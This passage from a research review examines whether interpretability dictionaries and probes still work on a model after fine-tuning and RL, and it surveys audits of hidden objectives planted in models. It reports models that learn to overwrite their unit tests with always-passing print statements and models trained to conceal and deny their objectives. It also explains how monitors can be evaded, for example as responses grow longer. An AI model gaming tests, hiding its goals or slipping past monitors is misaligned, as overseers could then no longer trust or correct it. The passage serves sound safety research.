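| Base model | 0.34 | About 70% | Under 5% |

The chat model's refusals therefore depend heavily on features already in the base dictionary, but mostly not on the ones that respond to harmful requests in the base model. Someone who studied only the base model would have picked the wrong features. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, because Galichin and colleagues read the base model's activations at a line break and the chat model's at the end of its chat template. The low similarity of 0.51 also means the 64 features leave out much of the direction, even though removing the approximation built from them works about as well as removing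 the full direction.

### Models that have moved further

Specialised fine-tuning can take a model further from its base. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a project for an AI safety course, tested a dictionary fitted to Mistral-7B on a version of that model trained for mathematics, and one fitted to Gemma 2B on a version trained to write Python. The mathematics model's activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with those of its base, and the base model's dictionary still worked reasonably well. For the Python model, the similarity was 0.67 and almost every score was much worse, although some features still seemed to transfer.

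This was again the first version of Gemma, which had already failed in Kissane's test after chat training alone. The Python model had also been through chat training, so the coding data may not have been the cause. Comparing activations is still a sensible first check because it takes little compute. A low average similarity is a good reason to distrust an old dictionary, but some rare behaviour may have changed even when the average is high.

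The worst recent figure comes from a model with more modern post-training. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used a dictionary from Qwen-Scope, a public set similar to Gemma Scope. The dictionary was trained on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, and Kazei applied it to the post-trained version. It explained only 50% of the variance after the last of the model's 28 layers. An earlier check had given 82%, but Kazei found it had used activations from the wrong layer.

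Post-training may not be the reason the dictionary explains only 50% of the variance. Kazei doesn't report how well the dictionary does on the base model at the same position, so readers can't tell how much accuracy was lost. The activations also come only from the last token of each prompt, so they aren't a fair sample of what the dictionary was trained to describe. Still, anyone who used this dictionary on this model would miss half of the variance at the position where the model computes how to begin its answer.

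### Whether the labels still hold

Kazei's experiment also shows that a feature can remain useful when the dictionary as a whole does badly. Old feature 2191 points towards words such as "As", which begin most of Qwen3's refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff..."), and it was active on every refusal. When Kazei added its direction to the model's activations on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, the most likely first word became a refusal opening on all 30.

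Only about 30% of the resulting answers were refusals, so "refusal" would be a misleading label for this feature. In the rest, the model began with "As of 2024" or something similar and then gave an answer. Forcing the model to start with "As", without changing its activations, produced refusals 37% of the time. The feature seems to control the first word, and the model then continues from that word.

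Another old feature was active on 97% of refusals, and its direction points towards words such as "Sorry". But Qwen3's refusals in this experiment didn't begin with apologies, and adding the feature's direction didn't produce an apologetic opening in any of 60 attempts. Someone who labelled the feature from those words, or from the prompts that activate it, would have expected the wrong behaviour.

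Good reconstruction is therefore necessary but not sufficient for reusing a dictionary. To check a label on a new checkpoint, researchers need to look at the texts that now activate the feature, then test what happens when they add or remove it. Looking at the texts would catch many of the features that Galichin and colleagues found active in new places. Adding or removing the feature is needed for cases like the backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues studied, which already existed in the base model but affected behaviour only after fine-tuning.

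Both tests take time, and one of Galichin's dictionaries has 65,536 features for a single layer. Researchers could start with the features whose activity has changed most. That would save a lot of work, but it would miss any feature that is active on the same texts as before but now has a different effect.

### Why a shared base matters

All of these later models started from the weights of the model the dictionary was built for. An old dictionary would probably fail to rebuild the activations of a model trained from different random weights at all. Kazei puts the cosine similarity expected by chance between two directions in 2,048 dimensions at about 0.02. The Python version of Gemma, where transfer had mostly failed, still had a cosine similarity of 0.67.

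If two separately trained models had learned the same concepts in the same arrangement, a single rotation would line up all their features, and a dictionary fitted to one model would work on the other. To find the rotation, researchers would have to run both models on the same text and match their activations. But the arrangements might agree only roughly, and perhaps least for rare concepts.

Shared pretraining makes it reasonable to try an old dictionary on a new checkpoint, and this is probably the strongest point in favour of a cap. If a cap leads a developer to keep its old base, an existing dictionary will already work to some extent on each new release. Investing in a dictionary for the base also seems wiser than investing in one for a particular release. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base partway through building R1, so a dictionary for the base would have been a more natural starting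 point for the final model than one for the checkpoint just before the restart.

A cap on compute would still allow developers to pretrain a new base model of the same size. Doing so would remove this advantage, at least until someone realigned the old dictionaries to the new model.

### Reasoning and agentic RL

Few direct tests cover the kind of training that a cap would encourage. The tests above used ordinary chat models, two specialised fine-tunes and a small Qwen3 model that can reason at length, although Kazei switched its reasoning off. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked words over several rounds. It reports that features stay stable through post-training, which in this case was supervised fine-tuning. None of these experiments follows a frozen dictionary through a long RL run, or applies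 one to a model after RL on long agentic tasks.

Some researchers train dictionaries directly on reasoning models, but this doesn't test whether an older dictionary would have worked. The closest evidence is still Fixed-SAE Track, where reconstruction got only slightly worse during a short RL run, but that wasn't a frozen transfer.

Even if RL barely changed the weights, the text would cause problems. Most of these dictionaries were trained on web pages, and they did noticeably worse on chats. A transcript of an agent running code and reading error messages probably differs from a web page even more than a chat does. Length may matter too. When Lieberum and colleagues tested their dictionaries on sequences of 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error rose quickly over the first few tokens and then kept rising slowly in the main activations. An agent's run can be hundreds of times as long. The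 dictionaries also did worst on multilingual texts, probably because their training data was mostly English. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which could cause similar problems.

RL changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning does, so a short RL run might degrade a dictionary's fit less than ordinary chat training would. Nobody knows how long an RL run can be before the old dictionary stops being useful.

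Researchers could answer this with Galichin's design. They would take a dictionary from the base model and apply it to checkpoints saved throughout a long RL run, first on a fixed set of texts and then on the model's own transcripts. They would also run the base model on those transcripts. The fixed texts would show how much the model had changed, and the base model's results would show how much of the remaining error came from unfamiliar text.

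### Updating an old dictionary

When an old dictionary no longer works well enough, the simplest remedy is to continue training it on the new model's activations. In the test where Yeo and colleagues' base dictionary added 0.125 to the loss, the updated version added only 0.032. In the original Mistral-7B experiments, 5 million tokens of further training gave a dictionary about as good as a new one trained on 800 million. Training on fewer tokens also requires less storage. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes to store the activations for 8 billion tokens from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. At that rate, 5 million tokens would take about 64 gibibytes, which fits on a laptop.

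Unlike training a new dictionary from scratch, updating the old one also keeps each feature's number and starting direction, so researchers can start from the old labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares dictionaries that differ only in their random starting weights. In one case, dictionaries with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. A new dictionary would therefore need new labels for many of its features even if the model hadn't changed. Updating can also make old labels inaccurate, because it changes the features' directions, but researchers can measure how far each feature has turned and recheck the ones that turned most.

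Another option is to leave the dictionary alone and translate the new model's activations into the old model's format. Researchers run both models on the same text and look for the matrix M that minimises

Σ ‖M·x_new − x_old‖²

The matrix M, fitted by ordinary least squares, maps the new checkpoint's activations to the old checkpoint's, and the old dictionary then takes M·x_new as its input. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, M has 16.8 million entries, while a dictionary with 65,536 features has about 537 million weights. This method should work well when training has rotated or stretched the whole activation space uniformly.

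It is a poor way to look for new motives, though, because M is fitted to make the new model look as much like the old one as possible, which would tend to remove differences such as a new motive. If only the new model represents some concept, M either discards it or turns it into a mixture of old features, with their old labels. The reconstruction score might improve while the description became less accurate.

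A developer could also try to prevent the drift by adding a penalty to the training objective:

L_total = L_train + γ · mean of ‖f(x_new) − f(x_old)‖²

Here f is the list of feature activities from the frozen dictionary, computed for both models on the same text, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Training takes more compute if the old model also has to process the text, or more storage if its activations are saved beforehand. If γ is large, the old features should stay active in roughly the same places, and their labels should stay accurate for longer.

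Some drift is necessary, however. Chat models seem to refuse harmful requests partly by using old features in new situations, so a strong penalty might prevent a model from learning to refuse. A developer could apply the penalty only to texts where it expects no change, but learning new behaviour on other texts could still change the features.

The penalty also applies only to what the dictionary detects. Kissane and colleagues' web-text dictionary left about a quarter of the variance in chats unexplained, and training could change much of that part without increasing the penalty. Under enough optimization pressure, a model might learn new behaviour mostly where the dictionary has no features, and the measured drift would stay low. To detect this, researchers would need a second dictionary or another tool that the developer never used in training.

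## Probes fitted to one checkpoint and used on another

A linear probe depends on a single direction in activation space, while a dictionary depends on thousands, so one might expect probes to hold up better under further training. Two studies tested whether probes still work after further training, and their results seem to disagree. Tsatsos (2026) found that probes for harmful requests, fitted to four base models, worked about as well on the models developers had made from them. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that a common kind of fine-tuning caused a large drop in probe performance in 43% of tests.

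### The two results

Both papers evaluate a probe by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Tsatsos applied each base model's probe, unchanged, to DeepSeek's reasoning model and to the developer's own instruction-tuned model. The paper also reports how far training had rotated the safety direction, which runs from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones. These are the results on XSTest, the set of prompts in which harmless and harmful questions share alarming words:

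| Base model | AUC on the base | Reasoning model: rotation and AUC change | Instruction-tuned model: rotation and AUC change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9°, −0.003 | 33.6°, −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1°, −0.011 | 24.2°, +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2°, +0.003 | 17.4°, +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5°, +0.010 | 17.1°, +0.006 |

The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. The old probes did lose some performance, since the new probe Tsatsos fitted to each successor beat the old one by 0.006 to 0.033. The table doesn't show this loss because harmful and harmless prompts had become slightly easier to tell apart in the successors, which roughly offset it. The test is also small enough that, for the reasoning model made from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the margin of error allows a loss of 0.045. But the result held up on 2,474 prompts from other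 sources, where the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

Duan fitted probes for four properties of a prompt on two small chat-trained models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then changed the models in twelve ways. Five were forms of quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. The other seven used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an addition of the size Duan used has 131,072 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

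Duan's results cover 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, probe, update, layer and random seed. Duan defined a large drop as a fall in AUC of at least 0.05. Quantization caused a large drop in 1–3% of cells, LoRA in 43%, and LoRA training on an already quantized model in 54%. The AUC ended up below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable, in about one in seven of the fine-tuned cells and in none of the cells with quantization alone.

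These percentages are less precise than the large number of cells makes them look. All 1,680 fine-tuned cells come from eight trained models, four for each starting model. The cells otherwise differ in the layer read, the subset of the same prompts used to refit the probe, and whether a LoRA addition was merged into the weights, which barely changes the model. Other training data might have given a figure well above or below 43%. The gap between fine-tuning and quantization is probably too large to be explained this way.

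### How a rotation affects a probe

Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts form two round clusters in activation space, with their centres d standard deviations apart, and that the probe measures position along the line between the centres. Its AUC is then

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. If training rotates the line between the centres by an angle θ, the old probe still measures along the old line. The centres are now only d·cos θ apart in that direction, while the spread of each cluster is the same as before, so the AUC becomes

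AUC = Φ(d·cos θ/√2)

If the cluster centres are 3 standard deviations apart, a 30° rotation reduces the distance the probe measures to 2.6, and the AUC falls from 0.983 to 0.967. If they are 1.5 apart, the distance falls to 1.3 and the AUC from 0.856 to 0.821, which is about twice the loss. Both losses are small because the cosine changes slowly at first. A 17° rotation reduces the distance by 4%, and a 35° rotation reduces it by 18%.

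Tsatsos used this formula to predict how much separation the old probes would lose. On the reasoning models, the old probes kept between 88% and 98% of the separation a new probe could achieve, which is 6 to 16 percentage points more than predicted from the angles. One likely reason is that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights, which leaves its scores unchanged. For example, suppose the line between the clusters points along (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the probe uses only the first number. If training turns the line to (0.8, 0, 0.6), it has rotated by 50°, but the distance between the cluster centres on the probe's scale is unchanged. Tsatsos calls this comparison exploratory, since it rests on four model families, and the instruction-tuned models didn't show the same pattern.

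Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts in the reasoning models. Tsatsos built 38 of them from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than average. Fine-tuning therefore seems to rotate most directions about as much, which makes the angle even less useful as a warning sign.

### Failures at an alarm threshold

Someone who uses a probe as a monitor has to choose the score at which it raises an alarm. AUC averages performance over all possible scores, so it can stay high while the monitor gets much worse at the chosen score.

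If the clusters are 3 standard deviations apart and the developer accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless centre, and the monitor catches 75% of harmful prompts. After a 30° rotation, it catches 61%, even though the AUC has fallen by only 0.016.

Duan's results follow this pattern. In the table, recall is the share of positive examples that the probe correctly identifies, and each change is the median over all updates, including quantization.

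| Probe | AUC before the update | Change in AUC | Change in recall at 1% false alarms | Cells with a large drop in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% |

The probe for high-stakes situations lost hardly any AUC but missed many more of the prompts it was meant to catch. The probe for personal information lost less recall than its drop in AUC suggests, probably because it caught few examples at such a strict threshold even before the update. All the recall figures are rough because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, so the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate depends on the scores of one or two prompts.

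Measuring recall at a fixed false-alarm rate normally involves choosing a new threshold for each model, so it could miss problems that arise when a developer keeps the old one. If fine-tuning raises every score by one standard deviation, the order of the prompts and the AUC don't change, but false alarms at the old threshold rise from 1% to 9%. If every score instead falls by the same amount, the share of harmful prompts the monitor catches drops from 75% to 37%.

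Something like this happened in one of Tsatsos's tests, which used OR-Bench, a set that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. At their default threshold, the probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of these requests on the base models and 38–68% on the reasoning models, although the AUC on this set changed by at most 0.042.

Changing the prompts hurt detection even more. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but on the same model it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Developers would therefore have to recheck their thresholds whenever people start using a model for something new, and agentic training is meant to lead to new uses.

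### Why the two studies differ

Most of the disagreement seems to come from what the probes were meant to detect, since the two studies roughly agree on the prompts they share. Those prompts come from XSTest, which Tsatsos used and from which Duan built the refusal probe, the most stable in that study. Despite its name, this probe separates unsafe prompts from safe ones and doesn't predict whether the model will refuse. Quantization caused only 16 of the 768 large drops, which is few enough to estimate limits for fine-tuning alone. The refusal probe had a large drop in at most 12% of fine-tuned cells, and the personal information probe had one in at least 82%.

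Part of the difference between probes comes from the AUC scale. With round clusters, a probe that starts at 0.993 needs a rotation of about 50° to lose 0.05, while one that starts at 0.848 needs only 36°. The scale doesn't explain the whole difference, because if we convert Duan's medians into distances between clusters, the probe for personal information still lost about a third of its separation and the refusal probe about 8%. Duan suggests that the presence of particular personal details is a narrow property that fine-tuning easily displaces. Some of the fine-tuning also taught the models to remove such details from text, so it may have changed the representation the probe depended on. Training on what a probe detects doesn't always disrupt it, since training on safety and refusal left the refusal probe comparatively stable.

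Tsatsos and Duan also chose layers differently. Tsatsos used the training prompts to choose the best layer for each probe. Duan gave equal weight to six fixed layers, from the fourth to the twenty-fourth, and left out only probes whose initial AUC was below 0.75. A developer would use the best layer, and might see fewer failures than Duan reports. But I doubt the choice of layer explains much of the gap, because a simpler classifier that Tsatsos tried at every layer never lost more than 0.030.

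The token position and the starting model may also matter. Duan read the last token of a prompt inside the chat template, just before the model begins its answer, while Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the plain prompt. Fine-tuning that teaches a new style of answer may have its largest effect just before the answer begins, but neither paper tests this. Tsatsos also started from base models, and later training made harmful prompts easier to separate. Duan's models had already been through that training, so more of it had less room to improve the separation.

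The amount of training doesn't seem to explain the difference. DeepSeek fine-tuned whole models on 800,000 samples, probably a much larger change than adding a small LoRA, yet the probes lost less.

In both studies, the probes got worse mostly because the model's representations had drifted, not because the information was lost. Duan refitted probes to the updated models in 42 cells and typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC. A developer who keeps the labelled prompts can therefore repair most of these probes by refitting them.

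### Comparing a probe with the words alone

A classifier that uses only the words of a prompt works equally well for every checkpoint, because it never uses the model. A probe that has mostly learned to recognise alarming words would also seem to transfer well. Researchers need to know how much better a probe does than a text-only classifier to judge whether its stability across checkpoints reflects anything about the model.

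Tsatsos trained a text classifier on short sequences of characters from the same XSTest prompts. It reached an AUC of 0.728 on types of prompt it hadn't seen, and the probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher. On OR-Bench, the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. The Llama probe scored lowest and was barely distinguishable from the text classifier, so its successful transfer is weak evidence about Llama's internal representations. The probe for the largest Qwen model scored 0.20 higher than the text classifier, so its transfer is much better evidence.

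Tsatsos cites an earlier result that was worse for probes. Cheng Wang and others (2026) found that probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. Simple word counts worked just as well, and both failed on new kinds of prompts. Duan doesn't report a text-only comparison, although a program that searches for text patterns might find many kinds of personal information without access to the model.

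Tests of a probe meant to detect a motive should include a comparison with someone who reads only the model's transcript. If that reader can spot the cheating as reliably as the probe does, the probe is faster but provides no new information about the model.

### Probes across RL checkpoints

Neither study provides much evidence about RL. Duan did not test it, and Tsatsos tested only checkpoints that another project had trained from these base models by RL alone. The checkpoints' activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base models', and the probes' AUC changed by no more than 0.002. Tsatsos draws no conclusion from this because the models had barely changed, so the result doesn't show whether the probes would still work after a larger change.

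*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on a longer series of checkpoints from OLMo-3, an open model whose developer published many intermediate stages. The probes are small neural networks that take activations from every layer and predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. In the reasoning version of the model, a probe trained at step 200 had an AUC of 0.787 at step 1,200, no worse than the 0.778 of a probe trained at step 1,200.

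That is encouraging, but the paper doesn't say whether those steps were RL or an earlier stage of post-training. The set of hard questions also probably changes little from one checkpoint to the next, so a probe could do well for a long time by recognising them. A probe for a motive may have no similarly stable feature of the prompt to rely on.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tested probes on reward hacking during RL. They trained two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems. The models could overwrite the function that tested their code, although the prompt never suggested it. At first the models often tried this and failed, because they wrote new tests that their own code couldn't pass. They then went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success. After about 25 training steps, they learned to replace the tests with print statements that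 always passed, and this soon became their main strategy.

Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences, unrelated to programming, that differed only in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut. They subtracted the average activations of one group from those of the other to get a direction for taking shortcuts. They did the same for deception and for awareness of being evaluated. Each direction, recomputed after RL, had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, even in the models that had learned to cheat.

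The shortcut direction also still separated attempts that cheated from those that didn't, with an AUC of 0.97. Directions for wordiness, formality and code style scored between 0.51 and 0.57, so the result wasn't just a general change in the activations during training. The directions for deception and evaluation awareness tracked cheating less closely, so someone with only a deception probe might have missed much of it.

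This is the best evidence here that a frozen probe can keep working through RL that teaches bad behaviour. But the models were small, and the cheating began within a few dozen steps and was visible to anyone who read the code. A high shortcut score also doesn't show why the model cheats, because a model seeking reward and a scheming model could both get that score by rewriting the same tests.

Longer training may also make probes fail simply because responses get longer. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that simple probes which averaged over a response, or used only its last token, became easy to evade as responses grew longer during RL. For example, if 20 suspicious tokens score 5 each and the rest score zero, the average is 0.5 for a response of 200 tokens but 0.05 for one of 2,000. The monitor fails even though the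 probe's direction still works perfectly at each token. Reasoning models often write longer responses as RL continues, as R1-Zero did, and agentic tasks are longer still.

### Changes in how a model refuses

A probe that detects harmful requests can keep working while the mechanism that produces a refusal changes. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three base models to refuse harmful requests. The methods were ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on answers that first reason about safety, and ORPO, a preference method that learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers.

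Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The reasoning method's direction differed most in all three models. The directions from the two more similar methods still differed a good deal in Gemma 2 9B, where their cosine similarity fell to 0.72 in the late layers, an angle of about 44°. The components involved in refusal also changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the component with the strongest effect was a single attention head (which moves information between tokens) after ordinary fine-tuning, but one that processes each token separately after the reasoning method.

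Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method, and not only the data, shapes refusal. But ORPO needed a different training set of 11,179 pairs, so differences between it and the other methods could also come from the data. They also tested no RL, because they excluded methods that generate new answers during training. Still, if two kinds of supervised fine-tuning can produce different mechanisms, there is little reason to assume that RL will preserve either one. A probe that predicts whether a model will refuse seems more likely to need refitting after RL than one that only detects harmful requests.

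It can also be hard to tell whether the probe has failed or the model has changed. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fitted truth probes to two unmodified models, then fine-tuned the models on documents about an invented reality. The probes' AUC at separating real things from fiction fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on Qwen3-14B, but only from 0.84 to 0.82 on the larger Llama-3.3-70B.

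The labels in this test describe the world, but the probe is supposed to measure what the model believes. After the fine-tuning, Qwen gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%, so even an accurate probe of its beliefs would have matched the true labels less well. The change in beliefs probably isn't the full explanation, because the probe's scores changed mainly for real things, while the model's answers changed mainly for invented ones. Similarly, a low score from a probe for a motive after RL could mean that the motive has gone or that the probe no longer detects it. Researchers would need independent evidence of the motive to find out which.

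None of these studies follows a probe for deception or reward hacking through a long RL run on agentic tasks. Tsatsos mentions work by Bergen and others (2026), whose reward-hacking probes transferred to test environments they hadn't been trained on, but the model stayed the same. Under a pretraining cap, the tasks and the model would change at once.

### Repairing a probe without labels

Refitting a probe requires labelled examples. Duan tested an alternative that needs none and is closely related to the translation matrix described above for dictionaries. A map A, fitted on unlabelled prompts, converts the new model's activations into the old model's format, and the old probe scores the converted activations. Once the developer has fitted A, only the new model has to run.

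Suppose the old model represents a harmful prompt as (3, 0) and a harmless one as (0, 0), and the probe uses the first number as its score. Fine-tuning rotates everything by 30°, so the harmful prompt becomes (2.6, 1.5) and its score falls from 3 to 2.6. A map fitted to pairs of activations will rotate everything back. Its first output is 0.87 times the first number plus 0.5 times the second, which gives 3 again for the harmful prompt. The map and the old probe together act as a new probe with weights (0.87, 0.5), obtained without anyone labeling a prompt.

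Duan tried this in 216 cells. In 105, the probe hadn't lost enough to need repair, and the map repaired the other 111. The standard was lenient, since a cell counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUC or rose above 0.70, but the typical result was much better. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. As controls, Duan tried random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations, and both made the probes much worse.

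The method requires the developer to have kept the old model. It also assumes that both models represent the property, that a fairly simple map connects the two representations, and that the unlabelled prompts include enough examples of the property to show how its representation changed. As with dictionaries, these conditions are more likely to hold if developers keep training the same base model.

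As with dictionaries, the map tends to remove whatever is new in the model. This does no harm if the probe detects a property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful, but it can hide a motive, which is a property of the model. Suppose RL adds a third number to the activation in the example, which is high when the model is trying to get a good score by any means. If this number doesn't help to predict the old activations, the fitted map gives it a weight of zero, and the old probe's output is the same whether or not the model has this motive.

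To find such a change, researchers could fit the map in the opposite direction, from the old activations to the new ones, and study what it fails to predict. A new motive could show up there, but so would any new skill, and researchers would still have to tell the two apart.

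## Experiments that plant a motive and then try to read it

Researchers can check whether they have found a model's motive if that motive was planted. One team trains an objective into a model and often trains the model to deny having it. Investigators who don't know the objective then study the model and try to identify it, and the first team scores their answer.

Such a test is harder than checking whether a known concept is active, and closer to what an auditor would have to do. But most of the objectives planted so far came from supervised fine-tuning on text that conveys them. Under a pretraining cap, people would worry more about motives that develop during long RL on many kinds of task.

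### One hidden objective and four teams

The best-known experiment appears in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), by Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic. They trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the networks that score answers in preference training, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, reward models supposedly favoured film recommendations and needless decimal places.

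*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes training that began with synthetic documents about 52 of these biases. Supervised fine-tuning and then RL taught the model to exploit the biases and hide the objective, and adversarial training taught it to resist questioning. So RL helped install this objective, but only after the model had been trained on written descriptions of the biases.

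*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) notes that some teams used sparse autoencoders to identify the behaviour and trace it to the training data. The dictionary in the interpretability audit had an advantage because its training data included the synthetic documents. Someone looking for a motive that nobody planted would have no such documents.

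The replication tested a dictionary without this advantage. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B and applied a public dictionary for the original Llama model. One feature was active when the altered model recommended films, added decimal places or exploited several other biases. It was also active on the synthetic documents, which suggests that training had linked these habits to what the documents said about reward models.

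In the original Llama, that feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text, and sometimes to text about machine learning, so its old label would have misled an auditor. The researchers knew where to look because they found the feature by adding up feature activity over the prompts they had used to train the behaviour. They ran no blind audit and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped in one.

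*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that uses two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilding accurate. Automated investigators with these descriptions found the cause of the 2025 model's behaviour more often than investigators without them, and could succeed without the model's training data. The descriptions contain some false details, such as naming a king whom the text never mentions, so the researchers look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens.

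### Fourteen behaviours and an automated investigator

Testing a tool on a single planted objective can't show whether it works in general. AuditBench therefore covers 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and hard-coding the answers to programming tests. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues installed each in Llama 3.3 70B with two kinds of supervised training. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour.

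The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on answers that reveal nothing. The other was KTO, a preference method that learns from fixed examples of good and bad answers, with the model's confessions as the bad ones. All the combinations gave 56 models.

The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every audit. An audit succeeded if any of the guesses was correct, a generous standard. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It generated many varied openings and had the model continue them as plain text.

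The tools that examine a model's internals helped only on the easier models. On models that had learned the behaviour from documents and learned to hide it through supervised fine-tuning, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had gone through KTO, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Dictionaries gave little benefit overall, though they helped in particular cases. The investigator found one model's opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 audits with ordinary chat, and in eight with a dictionary. The dictionary helped because its features related to AI governance suggested what to ask about.

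For the model that hard-coded answers to tests, the dictionary brought up features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. This seems a serious problem for reading motives from RL, because RL can teach this kind of cheating, and the investigator failed to identify it even with the evidence available. A better investigator might succeed, and Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available in late 2026.

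The training method greatly affected how often audits succeeded. Across all the tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and then from supervised examples of concealment. They succeeded in only 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which had learned the same 14 behaviours from conversations and then been trained with KTO. None of the models had been trained with RL, so AuditBench can't show how hard RL-trained models would be to audit.

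### A base dictionary that detected broad misalignment

OpenAI's persona-features study applied an old dictionary to later models and found the cause of emergent misalignment, a behaviour that nobody had planted directly. This misalignment can follow from training on insecure code or other narrow bad examples.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the GPT-4o base model. They applied it unchanged to the chat version of GPT-4o, before and after supervised fine-tuning on 6,000 incorrect answers about a subject such as health, law or car maintenance. They then narrowed down the features in three steps:

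1. Run both models on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, and rank the features by how much more active they became.
2. Steer with each of the top 1,000, adding its direction to the original model and subtracting it from the misaligned ones.
3. Keep the ten features that control misalignment most strongly, and read the texts that activate them.

The strongest feature was the "toxic persona" feature, which Marks and colleagues cite in support of the persona selection model. Several others related to sarcasm. In the main set of fine-tuned models, the change in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misalignment did not appear until the share of bad examples reached somewhere between 25% and 75%.

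This is a success for frozen transfer, because the old dictionary still worked after chat training and a further round of fine-tuning. But the researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An auditor might have noticed them, but would have had to pick them out of the list without knowing what mattered. Wang and colleagues call theirs a relatively straightforward case and say that longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

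In the same paper, the researchers also used RL to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with graders that rewarded inaccurate answers in four subjects. This model also became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a different character, including a "bad boy" persona. The dictionary was for GPT-4o, so the evidence for o3-mini comes from its answers and written reasoning, not its activations.

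Wang and colleagues argue that the RL result supports the persona explanation. A grader gives the model only a number, which carries much less information than thousands of written answers. If so little information can produce broad misalignment, the model probably already had a representation of a misaligned character that training strengthened. This inference seems reasonable, though it would be stronger if someone had found the same feature in o3-mini.

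With RL, a version of the model without safety training became much more misaligned than the ordinary version, whereas safety training made no meaningful difference with supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more in RL because the model learns from its own answers. An objective installed by supervised fine-tuning may therefore be a poor substitute for one that RL would produce in the same model.

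### When RL teaches a model to cheat

Reward hacking is a more realistic source of bad motives than a grader that deliberately rewards wrong answers. NIST, the US standards agency, writes that frontier developers have begun to encounter it as they use RL for complex tasks such as software development. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic studied misalignment that arises from reward hacking. Wang and colleagues had already reported a smaller test of the same idea.

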